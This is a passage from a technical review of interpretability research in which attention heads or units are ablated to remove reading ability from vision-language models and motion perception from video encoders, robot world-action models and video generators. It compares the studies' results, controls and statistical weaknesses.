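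The models could still read to some extent after the heads were removed. Adding words to the images lowered model G's accuracy from 83.2% to 46.7%, and removing the heads raised it only to 68.8%, which is about 60% of the lost accuracy. The other four models recovered a little over 70%. Blurring the text in the input images worked better in all five models, and raised model G's accuracy to 79.6%. Some information about the words must therefore reach the classification token without passing through the removed heads.

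### Finding the heads without testing accuracy

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, avoided the problem of a built-in limit on the loss by choosing heads without measuring object accuracy after each removal. They considered both where a head attends and what it writes. If *V* is the value that a head collects from a patch along some direction, *A* is the attention that the patch receives and *F* is the weighted average over all patches, then the patch's contribution is:

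*contribution = A × (V − F)*

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a patch with text, whose value is 2, and 40% to a patch without text, whose value is 0. The attention-weighted average is 1.2. The first patch contributes 0.6 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.48, and the second contributes 0.4 × (0 − 1.2) = −0.48. Since the method counts only positive contributions, this head's score for text would be 1, the maximum. Liu and colleagues didn't know which directions represent written words, so they tried many random ones and averaged the scores. By default, they selected heads that scored more than one standard deviation above the other heads in their layer, and looked only at the last fifth of the layers.

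In model H, this raised accuracy on the 1,000 pictures with handwritten notes from 53.4% to 76.2% and reduced the share classified by the written word from 42.0% to 14.4%. Averaged over five models, accuracy on these pictures was 71.7%, compared with 67.0% for the method of Hufe and colleagues when it used the same small set of images to choose heads. Ordinary accuracy still fell by less than 1 point. The default threshold selected 15 heads in model H. A stricter threshold that selected 4 gave a smaller improvement, and a looser one that selected 24 did about as well as the default.

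This is stronger evidence that the heads contribute little to ordinary object recognition, because the procedure did not exclude heads whose removal would harm it. The heads had much less influence in models that write answers. Liu and colleagues applied their method to the image encoders of seven such models, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families, and asked questions about objects in pictures with distracting text. Accuracy improved by 0.01 to 1.73 points.

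Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this kind of difficulty. Their method protects only the classification token, but many models pass the lists of numbers for all the patches to the language decoder, including patches that contain words. Liu and colleagues switched off the heads' contributions to every patch, but a patch containing a word still carries information from its own pixels and from earlier layers, which the decoder can use to identify the word.

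### Word-selective units in a language decoder

Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, removed units from the decoder to imitate dyslexia, which researchers have linked to reduced activity in a brain region called the visual word form area. Their main model was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL. They used a localizer from brain research to find units that responded more strongly to written words than to scrambled words, faces and objects.

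Honarmand and colleagues tested reading by showing the model strings of letters, such as "animal" or "ablood", and asking whether each was a real word. Guessing would score 50%. They set a dyslexia threshold of 65%, one standard deviation below the average human score. They then zeroed more and more of the most word-selective units in the decoder's MLP layers until accuracy on 400 strings fell below the threshold, which took 6.89% of the units. They tested the damaged model on another 100 strings and compared it with a model that had the same number of randomly chosen units zeroed in the same layers.

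| Test | Change after removing word-selective units | Change after removing random units |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real words from invented ones | −32% | −21% |
| Visual puzzles | No significant change | −21% |
| Choosing the picture that fits a sentence | +10% | −13% |

The changes are relative to the undamaged model. After the targeted ablation, word recognition fell below 65% on the new strings too. The random ablation impaired performance on the puzzles as much as reading and left word recognition above the threshold, so it did not produce a reading deficit.

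The targeted ablation impaired performance on the puzzles less than the random one did. Ranking the units would not produce this difference by itself. The result suggests that these units matter less for visual reasoning than most units in the same layers.

Honarmand and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other models, Molmo-72B and PixTral-12B. Reading declined significantly in both, but the puzzle score did not, so the effect is not limited to one model.

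### What the damaged model could still do with words

The puzzle test had only 12 items, so each was worth more than 8 percentage points. If a model could solve 60% of all such puzzles, its score on a random set of 12 would typically be off by about 14 points. Honarmand and colleagues averaged over 20 repetitions, but these varied the pictures used to find the units, not the puzzles. The repetitions therefore show that the result does not depend on one choice of localizer pictures, but they can't show that other kinds of visual reasoning survived. The sentence test adds some support, though neither test measures whether the model can name ordinary objects. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) also removes reading but uses a wider set of controls, with separate tests of counting, spatial reasoning and general questions about photographs.

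It is also unclear what the model lost. To decide whether a string is a real word, the model must identify the letters and have learned which words exist. In several of the published errors, the model copied the string correctly but misjudged it, so it could evidently still transcribe the letters. For instance, it called "yammerring" an invented word, although the test counts it as real, and it described "hus" as a real noun.

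This ambiguity is more serious because the units are in the language decoder, which also processes typed text. Removing them could therefore impair knowledge of words in any form. Giving the damaged model the same strings as typed text would help to settle this, but Honarmand and colleagues did not report such a test.

One of their results does suggest a visual component. The damaged model's accuracy at recognising words varied with the font, and was significantly higher with OpenDyslexic, a font designed for dyslexic readers, than with Arial. The undamaged model's accuracy was stable across fonts. A loss of vocabulary alone should not make accuracy depend on the font, although it might do so indirectly if some fonts are harder to read and the undamaged model had enough spare capacity to compensate.

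Honarmand and colleagues describe the deficit as sound-based because accuracy fell by 8% on strings that sound like other words but did not fall significantly on words with swapped letters, such as "golve" for "glove". However, the second result was close to the usual threshold for significance (*p* just above 0.059), and they reported no direct test of whether the two losses differed.

Removing word-selective units impaired reading selectively in only one type of layer. When Honarmand and colleagues removed these units from the image encoder, or from the component that connects it to the decoder, the puzzle score fell faster than the reading score. A unit in the encoder can therefore respond selectively to words even if reading depends on it no more than visual reasoning does. The replications in two other models matter because a selective result is easier to obtain when researchers choose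 the one type of layer that works.

Only setting the units to zero reliably produced the selective loss of reading. Increasing their activity somewhat had little effect, and multiplying it by 3.25 made the model produce nonsense.

### The missing reverse ablation

Neither Hufe and colleagues nor Honarmand and colleagues reported the reverse ablation, in which a model loses object recognition but can still read. Each study therefore shows at most a single dissociation. The random control in Qwen2-VL-72B makes it unlikely that reading was just the more fragile ability.

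Removing word-selective units from the self-attention layers of Qwen2-VL-72B's decoder seemed to impair the puzzles more than reading, which is the closest result to a reverse ablation. Honarmand and colleagues call this only a potential selectivity. They also chose the units for their response to words, whereas a proper reverse test would choose units or heads for their importance to recognizing objects, then check word recognition on new pictures.

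Such a test might be difficult in CLIP. The probes showed that information about objects accumulates gradually over the whole network, while information about words appears suddenly in the second half. There may therefore be no small group of late heads whose removal would abolish object recognition. Removing heads from many layers would probably impair reading as well, since the later layers depend on the output of the earlier ones to identify words.

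Reading text in pictures and reading typed text can be impaired separately to some degree by switching off different attention heads. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) compared heads that process text in pictures with "retrieval heads", which find relevant passages in typed text. Switching off 20 of the first kind lowered the score on questions about scanned documents by nearly 20%, to 59.7%. Switching off 20 retrieval heads lowered that score by only 9.2%, but substantially impaired answers to questions about typed passages. These results don't show whether reading can be impaired separately from object recognition.

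### Heads that read words and name objects

In decoders, the heads needed for reading may also name objects. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) studied this in four vision-language models. (OCR, or optical character recognition, is the reading of text in images.) They placed random English words on photographs, asked each model to transcribe them, and measured how strongly each decoder head's output favoured the correct word.

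Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top 10% of attention heads with their averages, and all four models lost the ability to transcribe text. Most of these heads were in late layers, and removing the same number of random late heads did less harm. By the usual standard, the top heads would count as specialised for reading.

The same heads attended to different parts of an image when the question changed. In a cartoon with a subtitle, the two highest-scoring heads of one model attended to the subtitle when the model had to transcribe text and to the mouse when it had to name the animal. When Feucht and colleagues forced the top heads of another model to attend to a bird's wing, the model answered "feathers". They also used the information that these heads pick up to edit one model's internal activity, which made it describe an ant as an iPod.

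Feucht and colleagues conclude that the heads turn whatever they attend to into words, so transcription is only one of their uses. If so, removing the heads should also impair object naming, and a researcher who tested only transcription would mistake a shared mechanism for one specific to reading.

*From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) similarly found, using a different method, that the attention heads that transcribe text in two generations of Qwen models overlapped with those that copy information in general. After training to specialise in transcription, the models mostly used the same heads, but how much each head contributed changed.

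These findings are compatible with the results from CLIP. CLIP's image encoder doesn't write answers, so it doesn't need heads that turn visual information into output words. Its heads for text pass information to the classification token, and some of them are active mainly when text is present. The evidence for separate reading heads is therefore stronger in the encoder than in the decoder.

### Wider searches for specialised heads

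In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) searched vision-language models for heads that serve many different functions, by looking for heads whose outputs correspond to particular groups of words. Every word in a model's vocabulary has a direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word. For a task such as recognising digits, they measured how much of the variation in each head's output the directions of the category names could explain, and ranked the heads by this share.

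They then reversed the sign of the selected heads' outputs. This has twice the effect of zeroing them, because a head that normally adds 3 in some direction now subtracts 3 instead of adding nothing. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing 32 heads severely impaired classification on six datasets, including digits, satellite images and textures. Reversing 32 other heads, randomly chosen from the same layers, did much less harm or none.

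The overlap between tasks is more relevant to reading. Many of the same heads were chosen for handwritten digits and photographed house numbers. Reversing the heads chosen for either dataset also lowered accuracy on traffic signs, some of which contain numbers. Reversing heads chosen for a dissimilar task tended to lower accuracy less. Basile and colleagues suggest that some heads help recognise numbers in all three settings.

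But these heads may produce number words rather than recognise numerals. The method selected heads using category names, which are the same ten in both digit datasets. Experiments on captions raise the same question. Reversing 16 heads removed nearly all colour words from LLaVA's captions while preserving over 80% of the score on a standard measure of caption quality. One caption changed from "a pink sweater" to "a sweater", but the model might still have answered correctly if asked whether the sweater was pink or blue.

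Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, divided visual questions into steps and assigned each step to one of eight functions. These included low-level vision (properties such as colour, shape and motion), high-level vision (objects and scenes), arithmetic and inference. For every head and function, they trained a probe to predict from the head's output whether the model was performing that function. They then almost completely suppressed the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes.

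In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, suppressing the attention heads for low-level vision reduced accuracy on steps that require it to 30%, compared with 83% after suppressing random heads. For high-level vision, the figures were 73% and 85%. Suppressing the heads for the function being tested generally impaired it more than suppressing the heads for another function. The separation was incomplete, since 18% of the selected heads in this model served more than one function.

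On other tests, the effect of suppressing the heads that the probes pick out varied greatly between models. Suppressing heads for high-level vision cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on general questions about photographs from 54% to 7%, but left the 7-billion-parameter version at 55%. Suppressing heads for arithmetic cut the smaller model's accuracy on a counting and arithmetic test from 94% to 0%, and the larger one's only from 70% to 59%.

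### Losing everything after a few units

A fall to 0% can also mean that a model no longer produces sensible answers of any kind. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, found that very little damage can cause this. They ranked the units of two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, by how active they were and, in one model, also by how much they affected its error. They then removed the top units in order.

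Removing five of about 350,000 units made LLaVA-1.5-7B collapse. These units were in the part of the MLP layers that Honarmand and colleagues had targeted in Qwen2-VL-72B. Removing four units from the MLP layers' final step was also enough. The damaged model gave empty answers or repeated itself endlessly, and it failed on typed text as well as on pictures. The same few units caused the collapse for all ten categories of picture. Removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

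The second model, InstructBLIP, was much more robust and was impaired only after losing at least 1,000 units. Both models first gave partly garbled answers and then abruptly failed completely.

After Lu and colleagues removed 17% to 30% of the units in LLaVA's image encoder, the model still wrote fluent descriptions, but these no longer matched the pictures. A vision-language model can therefore lose much of its visual ability without losing its language ability, but damage to a few units in the decoder can destroy both.

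This complicates the choice of a control ablation. If Qwen2-VL-72B also had five units on which everything depended, a random 6.89% of its units would include at least one of them about 30% of the time, and the damage could lower every score. A localizer that happened to avoid these units would then look selective by comparison. Lu and colleagues did not test models larger than 7 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether Qwen2-VL-72B has such units. Reporting the scores for each random set, not only their average, would show whether a few sets caused most of the damage.

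Garbled answers can also look like a reading deficit. Some of the errors that Honarmand and colleagues list are blank or meaningless responses, which give little evidence of whether the model could read the word. The puzzles required only a single-digit answer, so mild damage to the model's language might affect them less. The sentence test is evidence against this explanation, because the model had to give a reason before choosing a picture and its score still rose by 10%. Counting unusable answers separately from wrong ones would show how much of the 32% loss in word recognition came from language damage.

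## Removing motion perception from video models

Motion perception is harder to separate from recognition than reading is. Some of CLIP's text heads pass on little when a photograph contains no words, but in a clip of a rolling ball the same patches carry both the ball's identity and its movement. The results of two experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether motion and recognition can be separated. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed local attention in one band of a video encoder's layers, the encoder lost the direction of a moving ball but still recognized objects in photographs about as well as before. *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) reports that removing a quarter of the attention heads from similar encoders lowered the scores for actions, objects and motion direction together.

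### Units for appearance and units for movement

An older approach looked for motion in single units. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, sorted the units of video networks by the kind of information they carry. They made two kinds of video pair. A dynamic pair shows the same clip repainted in two artistic styles, so the movement matches but the colours and textures differ. A static pair shows two copies of a clip with their frames in different orders, so each frame's content matches but the movement does not. For each unit, they then calculated the correlation between its responses to the two members of a pair, over many pairs:

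*r = covariance(z₁, z₂) / √(variance(z₁) × variance(z₂))*

A unit counts as static if *r* exceeds 0.5 only for static pairs, dynamic if only for dynamic pairs, joint if for both, and residual if for neither. For example, a unit that detects green grass responds similarly when the frames change order but not when the grass turns purple, so it is static.

Almost all the single-pathway networks trained to recognise 400 human actions had mainly static and joint units in their last layer. The exception received many closely spaced frames. Dynamic units were also common in the fast pathway of SlowFast, which takes closely spaced frames while a second pathway takes widely spaced ones. This built-in split resembles that of the two-pathway networks trained on prediction. The training videos also mattered, since a single-pathway network that had no dynamic units when trained on the 400 actions developed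 some when trained on Something-Something v2 or Diving48 instead. But Diving48 is a weaker test of motion than its makers intended, because networks trained on shuffled frames lost relatively little accuracy on it.

Kowal and colleagues did not ablate the units. But if most units that respond to movement also respond to appearance, removing all of them would remove information about appearance too. Ablating units in an ordinary video network is therefore unlikely to impair motion perception alone.

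### Where direction becomes readable

Joseph and colleagues looked for a particular depth in the network instead. They attached linear probes to every layer of V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting its own representation of hidden parts of a video, and of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in the hidden pixels. Their main test set had 392 clips of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. For each combination, the ball started from seven random positions, so its starting point did not predict its direction.

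The probes could read speed and acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys, a set of computer-generated clips. In the impossible clips, for example, an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy on this test jumped from about 50%, which is chance, to between 85% and 95%. It was highest in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not show it reliably.

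The jump also appeared in a probe for detecting shuffled frames, but not in probes for counting objects, naming photographs or classifying the actions in Something-Something v2. It therefore does not simply reflect all information becoming readable at this depth.

Direction signals exist before this point, but they are tied to particular places in the frame. Between layers 7 and 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, single patches began to carry usable information about direction, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half too.

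Camera motion is most readable at a different depth. *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani and colleagues, 2026) probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 for camera movements such as panning, tilting and zooming. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a clip with the movement above a clip without it, so chance is 50%. The best scores were above 90% and came from layers 60% to 70% of the way through the models. Joseph and colleagues did not test camera motion, so their ablation may not have removed motion perception as a whole.

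Musa and colleagues also found that both models were near chance on IntPhys 2, which has a more varied set of possible and impossible events. The ability that Joseph and colleagues call physical reasoning may therefore be quite narrow, and a lower score on the original IntPhys is best read as a loss of sensitivity to certain irregularities in simple scenes.

### Suppressing local attention

Around a third of the way through the network, some attention heads have an unusually short range, while others still connect distant parts of the clip. The encoder divides a 16-frame clip into eight time steps of two frames each, and each step into 196 patches. To test whether the short-range connections matter, Joseph and colleagues set the attention weights from each patch to its neighbours to zero in these layers, and scaled up the remaining weights so that they still added up to 1. They varied how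 far the blocked neighbourhood extended in space, time, or both.

| Attention blocked | Ball direction (R²) | Possible or impossible | Naming photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both: 3 patches, 1 step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Within 4 time steps | 0.82 | 50.6% | 28.0% |
| Within 6 time steps | 0.80 | 50.8% | 25.6% |
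| Both: 13 patches, 6 steps | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

Blocking attention to nearby patches alone, or to nearby moments alone, barely affected the encoder's ability to detect the direction of motion, but blocking both nearly abolished it. The encoder seems to have at least two ways of obtaining direction, either of which is almost enough by itself. A researcher who tried only one kind of block would have concluded that local attention hardly matters for direction.

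The thresholds in the last row, 13 patches and six steps, cover almost the whole clip. Blocking that much attention cut naming to a third of its original score, so only the narrower blocks impaired motion perception selectively.

How much information about direction survives also depends on the probe used to measure it. After attention was blocked within nine patches, a probe that averages over the whole clip could still decode direction with an R² of 0.92, but most of the information was lost at individual locations, where R² for single-patch probes fell from 0.72 to 0.14.

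Three problems weaken the conclusion that motion was selectively lost. Joseph and colleagues don't report a control in which they blocked an equal amount of attention at random or in other layers. They also don't specify whether they retrained the probes after blocking attention, so some of the information about direction that seemed lost might still be present in a different form. Finally, the naming task used photographs, in which nothing moves, so it probably didn't depend on comparing nearby moments. A stricter test would measure whether the damaged encoder can still identify the moving objects in the same clips used to test its judgment of direction.

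### A crossed pattern in the results

The same results contain stronger evidence of separation, which Joseph and colleagues do not discuss. Blocking attention within six time steps left direction at 0.80 and naming at 25.6%. Blocking it within three patches and one time step left direction at 0.14 and naming at 33.1%. The first block therefore impaired naming more than the second did, but impaired direction less. A single resource that benefits both abilities could not produce this pattern, however fragile motion perception might be.

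The long block harmed both abilities, which weakens the double dissociation. R² for direction fell by about a sixth, and naming accuracy fell by about a quarter. Blocking attention may also give later layers unfamiliar mixtures of distant patches, and part of each loss would then come from those mixtures rather than from the missing information. Still, the double dissociation makes it unlikely that direction was impaired in the original experiment only because it was the harder task.

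Whether direction or physical plausibility suffers more also depends on which attention is blocked. Removing attention within four time steps left direction at 0.82 but plausibility judgements at chance. The combined block nearly eliminated direction but left plausibility at 61.7%. IntPhys has 360 labelled clips, so the 11-point gap between the two plausibility scores is roughly three standard errors. The two abilities can therefore fail to different degrees, even though they become readable at the same depth and both depend on local attention.

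### Separate subspaces that depend on the same attention

Joseph and colleagues also compared the directions in the encoder's activity that their probes used. They collected the probe weights for the ball's direction into one subspace, *A*, and those for physical plausibility into another, *B*. The overlap is the fraction of *B* that lies within *A*:

*overlap = ‖QₐᵀQᵦ‖² / dim(B)*

The columns of *Qₐ* and *Qᵦ* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, so the numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between each column of *Qₐ* and each column of *Qᵦ*. The overlap is 1 if *A* contains *B*, and 0 if the two are completely perpendicular.

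In layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, the subspace for the ball's direction had 136 dimensions out of 1,024, and the one for plausibility had 15. The direction subspace contained 12.9% of the plausibility subspace, close to the 13.3% (136/1,024) that a random subspace of its size would contain on average. The average angle between the two subspaces was 69 degrees, which is also about what chance would produce for a subspace this large.

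Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoder does not compute direction once and then use the result to judge plausibility. Both abilities still suffer without local attention. This is possible because attention can bring information about movement to a patch, and later weights can write two different results into separate directions in activation space. Even with separate representations, then, removing one subspace might impair only one ability, while blocking the attention that supplies both would impair both.

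The overlap would probably also be at chance level if the probe weights were mostly noise. The ball dataset had far fewer clips than the layer has dimensions, so many different sets of weights would have fitted it well. Training one set of probes on each half of the ball clips would show how much two subspaces for the same ability overlap. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how different the subspaces for direction and plausibility are.

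*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reported a similar separation in a smaller, 12-layer VideoMAE. The angle between the direction for plausibility and one for leftward or rightward motion was exactly 90 degrees. However, two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular.

Alam could also change the model's judgement from "possible" to "impossible" by adding a multiple of a single direction to every patch. This was almost certain to succeed, because the judgement came from the same probe that had supplied the direction. The probe read the activity at layer 5, so changes in later layers could not have affected it. Alam nevertheless takes the intervention's lack of effect after layer 5 as evidence that plausibility is localised there or earlier.

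### Why one push does not change the ball's direction

The ball's direction resists such simple control because the encoder represents it in many places at once. Joseph and colleagues modelled each unit's response, *y*, to a ball moving at angle *θ* as a wave:

*y = b₀ + b₁cos θ + b₂sin θ*

The unit responds most strongly at the angle whose tangent is *b₂*/*b₁*, with the signs of *b₁* and *b₂* determining the quadrant. For example, if *b₁* = *b₂* = 1, this angle is 45 degrees. Most MLP units at the end of the band responded to direction in this way. Two numbers that behave like the cosine and sine of an angle are enough to specify a direction, and the encoder appears to contain many such pairs.

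Suppose a probe averages 20 copies of the pair, all pointing to 0 degrees. Changing one copy to 90 degrees moves the average to only 3 degrees, and changing ten copies moves it to 45 degrees.

The steering experiments are consistent with this. In the strictest one, Joseph and colleagues found the relevant directions using 240 clips, then used them to try to make the model represent the ball in 103 other clips as moving at 90 degrees. They measured the result with a new probe trained only on those other clips. Before steering, the probe's estimates differed from the target by 82.9 degrees on average. The error stayed above 50 degrees when they used directions from up to five of the original probes, and fell to 11.9 degrees when they used directions from 20.

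Blocking local attention does more damage than removing a few units would, probably because it disrupts the process that produces the copies and so can affect all of them at once.

### Ranking heads by random joint ablation

The experiment by Yang and colleagues removes whole heads from anywhere in the network. They studied V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE and VideoMAE V2, using versions with 24 layers of 16 heads each, or 384 heads in total. Because removing one head at a time can miss redundant heads, they removed a random 25% of the heads, or 96, in each of 3,000 trials, replacing each head's output with its average over the training videos. They then trained a new linear classifier on the damaged encoder's activity and measured the loss of accuracy. A head's importance is:

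*I(h) = (1/Nₕ) Σ D(Sₙ), summed over the trials in which h was removed*

*D(Sₙ)* is the loss of accuracy in trial *n*, *Sₙ* is the set of heads removed in that trial, and *Nₕ* is the number of trials that removed head *h*, about 750 for each head. Each of those trials also removed 95 other heads, so only differences between heads are informative. If accuracy falls by an average of 12 points in trials that remove head A and 10 points in trials that remove head B, then A is more important.

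This method can detect heads that compensate for each other, because about a quarter of the trials that remove one head of such a pair also remove the other. The losses in those trials raise the importance assigned to both heads.

Yang and colleagues ranked the heads by their importance for recognising ten kinds of action from Something-Something v2, such as throwing and folding. They then removed the top 96 heads and tested performance on three other tasks. The object task used clips of nine activities involving musical instruments. The direction task was to tell whether someone pushed or pulled an object left or right, and the outcome task was to tell whether an action succeeded.

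| Model | Actions | Objects | Direction | Outcome | Heads in both top sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −34.3 | −30.6 | −31.1 | −19.3 | 57 |
| VideoMAE | −25.7 | −51.6 | −10.0 | −11.8 | 46 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −27.9 | −26.6 | −20.7 | −16.1 | 51 |
| VideoMAE V2 | −23.9 | −11.1 | −8.9 | −6.1 | 34 |

The losses are in percentage points. The last column compares the top 96 heads for actions with the top 96 from a separate ranking for objects. Two random sets of 96 would share 24 heads on average. Removing the 96 least important heads had much smaller effects on most tasks and sometimes improved the scores. However, each test had fewer than 300 clips, so changes of a few points could be chance.

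Further tests suggest why these heads matter for so many tasks. When Yang and colleagues kept only the less important half of V-JEPA's heads, the model's representations of different videos became more alike in the deeper layers, which would make the videos harder to classify, whatever the task.

### Whether the two results conflict

Yang and colleagues ranked heads by their importance for recognising actions, and many of the top heads turned out to be important in general. Finding heads that matter for motion but not for objects would also require each head's importance for direction, which they did not estimate. Their results leave many candidates for such heads. Even in V-JEPA, where the top sets for actions and objects overlap most, 39 of the 96 heads in each set are missing from the other, and in VideoMAE V2, 62 are missing.

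Similar losses in percentage points can also reflect different amounts of damage, because guessing gives 50% on the direction task but only 11% on the object task. If the intact V-JEPA scored 95% on both, a loss of 31.1 points would remove 69% of its above-chance accuracy on direction, while a loss of 30.6 points would remove 36% of it on objects. The ablation would then have harmed motion perception considerably more than object recognition.

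In VideoMAE, the score for recognizing objects fell by over five times as many points as the score for judging direction. This could mean that object recognition depended more on the removed heads, or that VideoMAE was never good at judging direction, so that score could not fall much.

The two studies also differed in what they damaged and how they tested object recognition. Joseph and colleagues changed where patches could attend within one band of layers, and tested still photographs in 1,000 categories. Yang and colleagues removed whole heads throughout the network, and tested clips of people playing instruments. Recognising someone playing the violin may involve seeing how the bow moves, so losing only motion perception could still lower that score. The results are therefore compatible. Many heads support several abilities, but more specific damage can still affect motion much more than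 the recognition of stills.

### Local heads and recovery after damage

Both studies also found that short-range attention is important. Heads that attend to nearby patches tended to be more important in all four models that Yang and colleagues tested. Removing the 25% of V-JEPA's heads with the shortest spatial range lowered its score on actions by 43.6 points, while removing the 25% ranked most important lowered it by 34.3. The average importance of each head therefore underestimates the combined effect of some groups of heads.

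Yang and colleagues slightly altered the central patch of a clip and measured how strongly distant patches responded. In early layers, distant patches responded more when the encoder had only its long-range heads than when it had only its short-range heads. In deeper layers the reverse was true, because information that moves a few patches per layer can cross the whole picture after several layers.

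Removing short-range heads throughout the network also substantially impaired object recognition, whereas blocking local attention in one band had a narrow effect. This suggests that short-range attention outside that band contributes to recognising objects. Testing each layer separately on both abilities, with the same kind of ablation, would show whether it does.

Much of what the local heads do doesn't require attention that adapts to the content of the video. Yang and colleagues replaced the attention of the removed heads with fixed weights that depended only on how far apart two patches were in space and time. The heads still passed on information from the current video, but always from the same relative positions, much as a convolutional filter does. This recovered 56% of the loss on actions for the most spatially local heads and 75% for the most temporally local ones, compared with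 27% for the most important heads.

V-JEPA also regained some of its lost abilities without having the removed heads restored. Yang and colleagues removed the more important half of its heads and retrained only the MLP layers on the original prediction task, without labels for actions or objects. After one pass through the Something-Something v2 training videos, accuracy on both actions and objects had partly recovered. The remaining heads must therefore have carried useful information that the old MLP layers could not use. A developer who wanted to remove motion perception permanently would need to check that brief retraining did not restore it.

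### Searching for motion heads directly

A direct search for motion heads starts from how the picture moves. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads*, did this in models that control robots by predicting both future video and the robot's next actions. For each head, they calculated the displacement implied by its attention from a patch *p* to the patches *p′* of the previous frame:

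*u(p) = Σ A(p, p′) × (x(p) − x(p′))*

*A* is the attention weight and *x* is a patch's position. If a patch in column 10 gives 80% of its attention to column 8 and 20% to column 10, the implied displacement is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 columns to the right. Zhu and colleagues compared these displacements with optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moved, and selected the heads whose directions matched it best. They also selected "next-interaction" heads, which depend strongly on where the robot will next grasp or release something. The two sets shared no heads in Zero-WAM, the study's main model.

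The undamaged model completed 57.9% of attempts at six tasks it had not practised. Zeroing 48 of its 720 video heads, chosen for motion, cut its success rate to 0.9%, while zeroing 48 random heads left it at 47.4%. Zeroing 24 next-interaction heads cut it to 40.6%, compared with 53.9% for 24 random ones. The robot tended to miss its target without the next-interaction heads, whereas removing the motion heads made objects in the predicted video leave ghostly traces and the robot stall.

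This is good evidence that the motion heads matter, but a task requires seeing, planning and moving, so we can't tell from a failure which of these went wrong. The model's prediction errors are more specific. Removing the next-interaction heads made the predicted actions worse but left the predicted video about as good as after a random ablation. Removing the motion heads made both worse. The separation is therefore one-sided, since neither removal worsened the video alone. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether a model without its motion heads could still recognise objects.

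In four other models, the effect ranged from almost nothing to losing more than half of the successes. Removing motion heads left success rates of 90.5% in Fast-WAM and 98.5% in OpenWAM-α, each about 1 point lower than after random ablations. The rate was 75.8% in Motus, compared with 85.0% after a random ablation, and 37.5% in Cosmos3-Edge, compared with 96.6%. Zhu and colleagues attribute these differences to how each model produces its actions. Fast-WAM, for example, doesn't generate future frames while controlling the robot, so its motion heads have no sequence of frames to compare. A head can therefore closely match the movement in a video without being necessary for the task being measured.

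*Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) describes a related division in models that generate video. Attention heads that connect frames track movement more accurately than heads that work within a frame, and heads that concentrate attention on few patches better preserve the layout of the scene.

### A null result in video generators

Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, tested whether heads that develop a distinctive pattern across frames are needed for coherent video. They trained nine generators based on Open-Sora, a design in which one set of heads works within frames and another set, the temporal heads, provides the only exchange between them. For each temporal head, they measured how narrowly it distributes its attention over the 16 frames of a clip:

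*concentration = 1 − H / log 16*

*H* is the entropy of the attention weights, averaged over the attending frames. The concentration is 0 if a head attends equally to all frames and 1 if each frame attends to just one. If each frame divides its attention equally between two frames, *H* is log 2 and the concentration is 0.75.

In one run of the middle-sized model, the average concentration of all 448 temporal heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110 during training, but that of 16 heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488. Most of the selected heads that Ha and colleagues inspected came to attend to either the same frame or a neighbouring one. One might expect a head that compares successive moments to attend to a neighbouring frame.

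Before generating any videos, Ha and colleagues registered two predictions about removing ten of these heads. The videos would be less coherent than the undamaged model's, and less coherent than those made after removing ten random heads. They generated videos from 32 prompts under each condition, starting from identical noise. They measured incoherence by warp error, roughly the mismatch left after shifting one frame along the estimated motion to line it up with the next. Warp error averaged 0.0285 for the undamaged model, 0.0257 without the selected heads and 0.0254 without the random ones. Neither prediction held (*p* = 0.983 and 0.939).

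The measure makes this null result hard to interpret. A video in which nothing moves has almost no warp error, and within each condition warp error rose almost in step with the amount of motion (a rank correlation of about 0.91). An ablation that suppressed motion would therefore seem to improve the video. This may have happened, since the average movement between frames fell from 3.55 pixels to 2.65 (25%) without the selected heads and to 3.23 (9%) without the random ones. The larger drop would suggest that the selected heads contribute more to motion, but Ha and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, and the difference between the two ablations was not significant (*p* = 0.062).

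A generator that produces less movement has not necessarily lost the ability to represent it. A more informative test would be to prompt it for specific movements, such as a ball rolling left, and count how often the videos show the requested movement and how often they still show a ball. Researchers who change a video generator's weights to make it unlearn a particular motion need a similar pair of scores.

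The runs also differed in which heads specialised. Selected heads appeared in the first temporal layer of every run, but their positions within that layer matched no more often than chance. One head attended mainly to the next frame in one run and to the previous frame in another, although the two networks differed only in their random starting point. A list of motion heads from one trained model therefore can't be reused on another, even one with the same design and training data.

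## What internal signals show about depth

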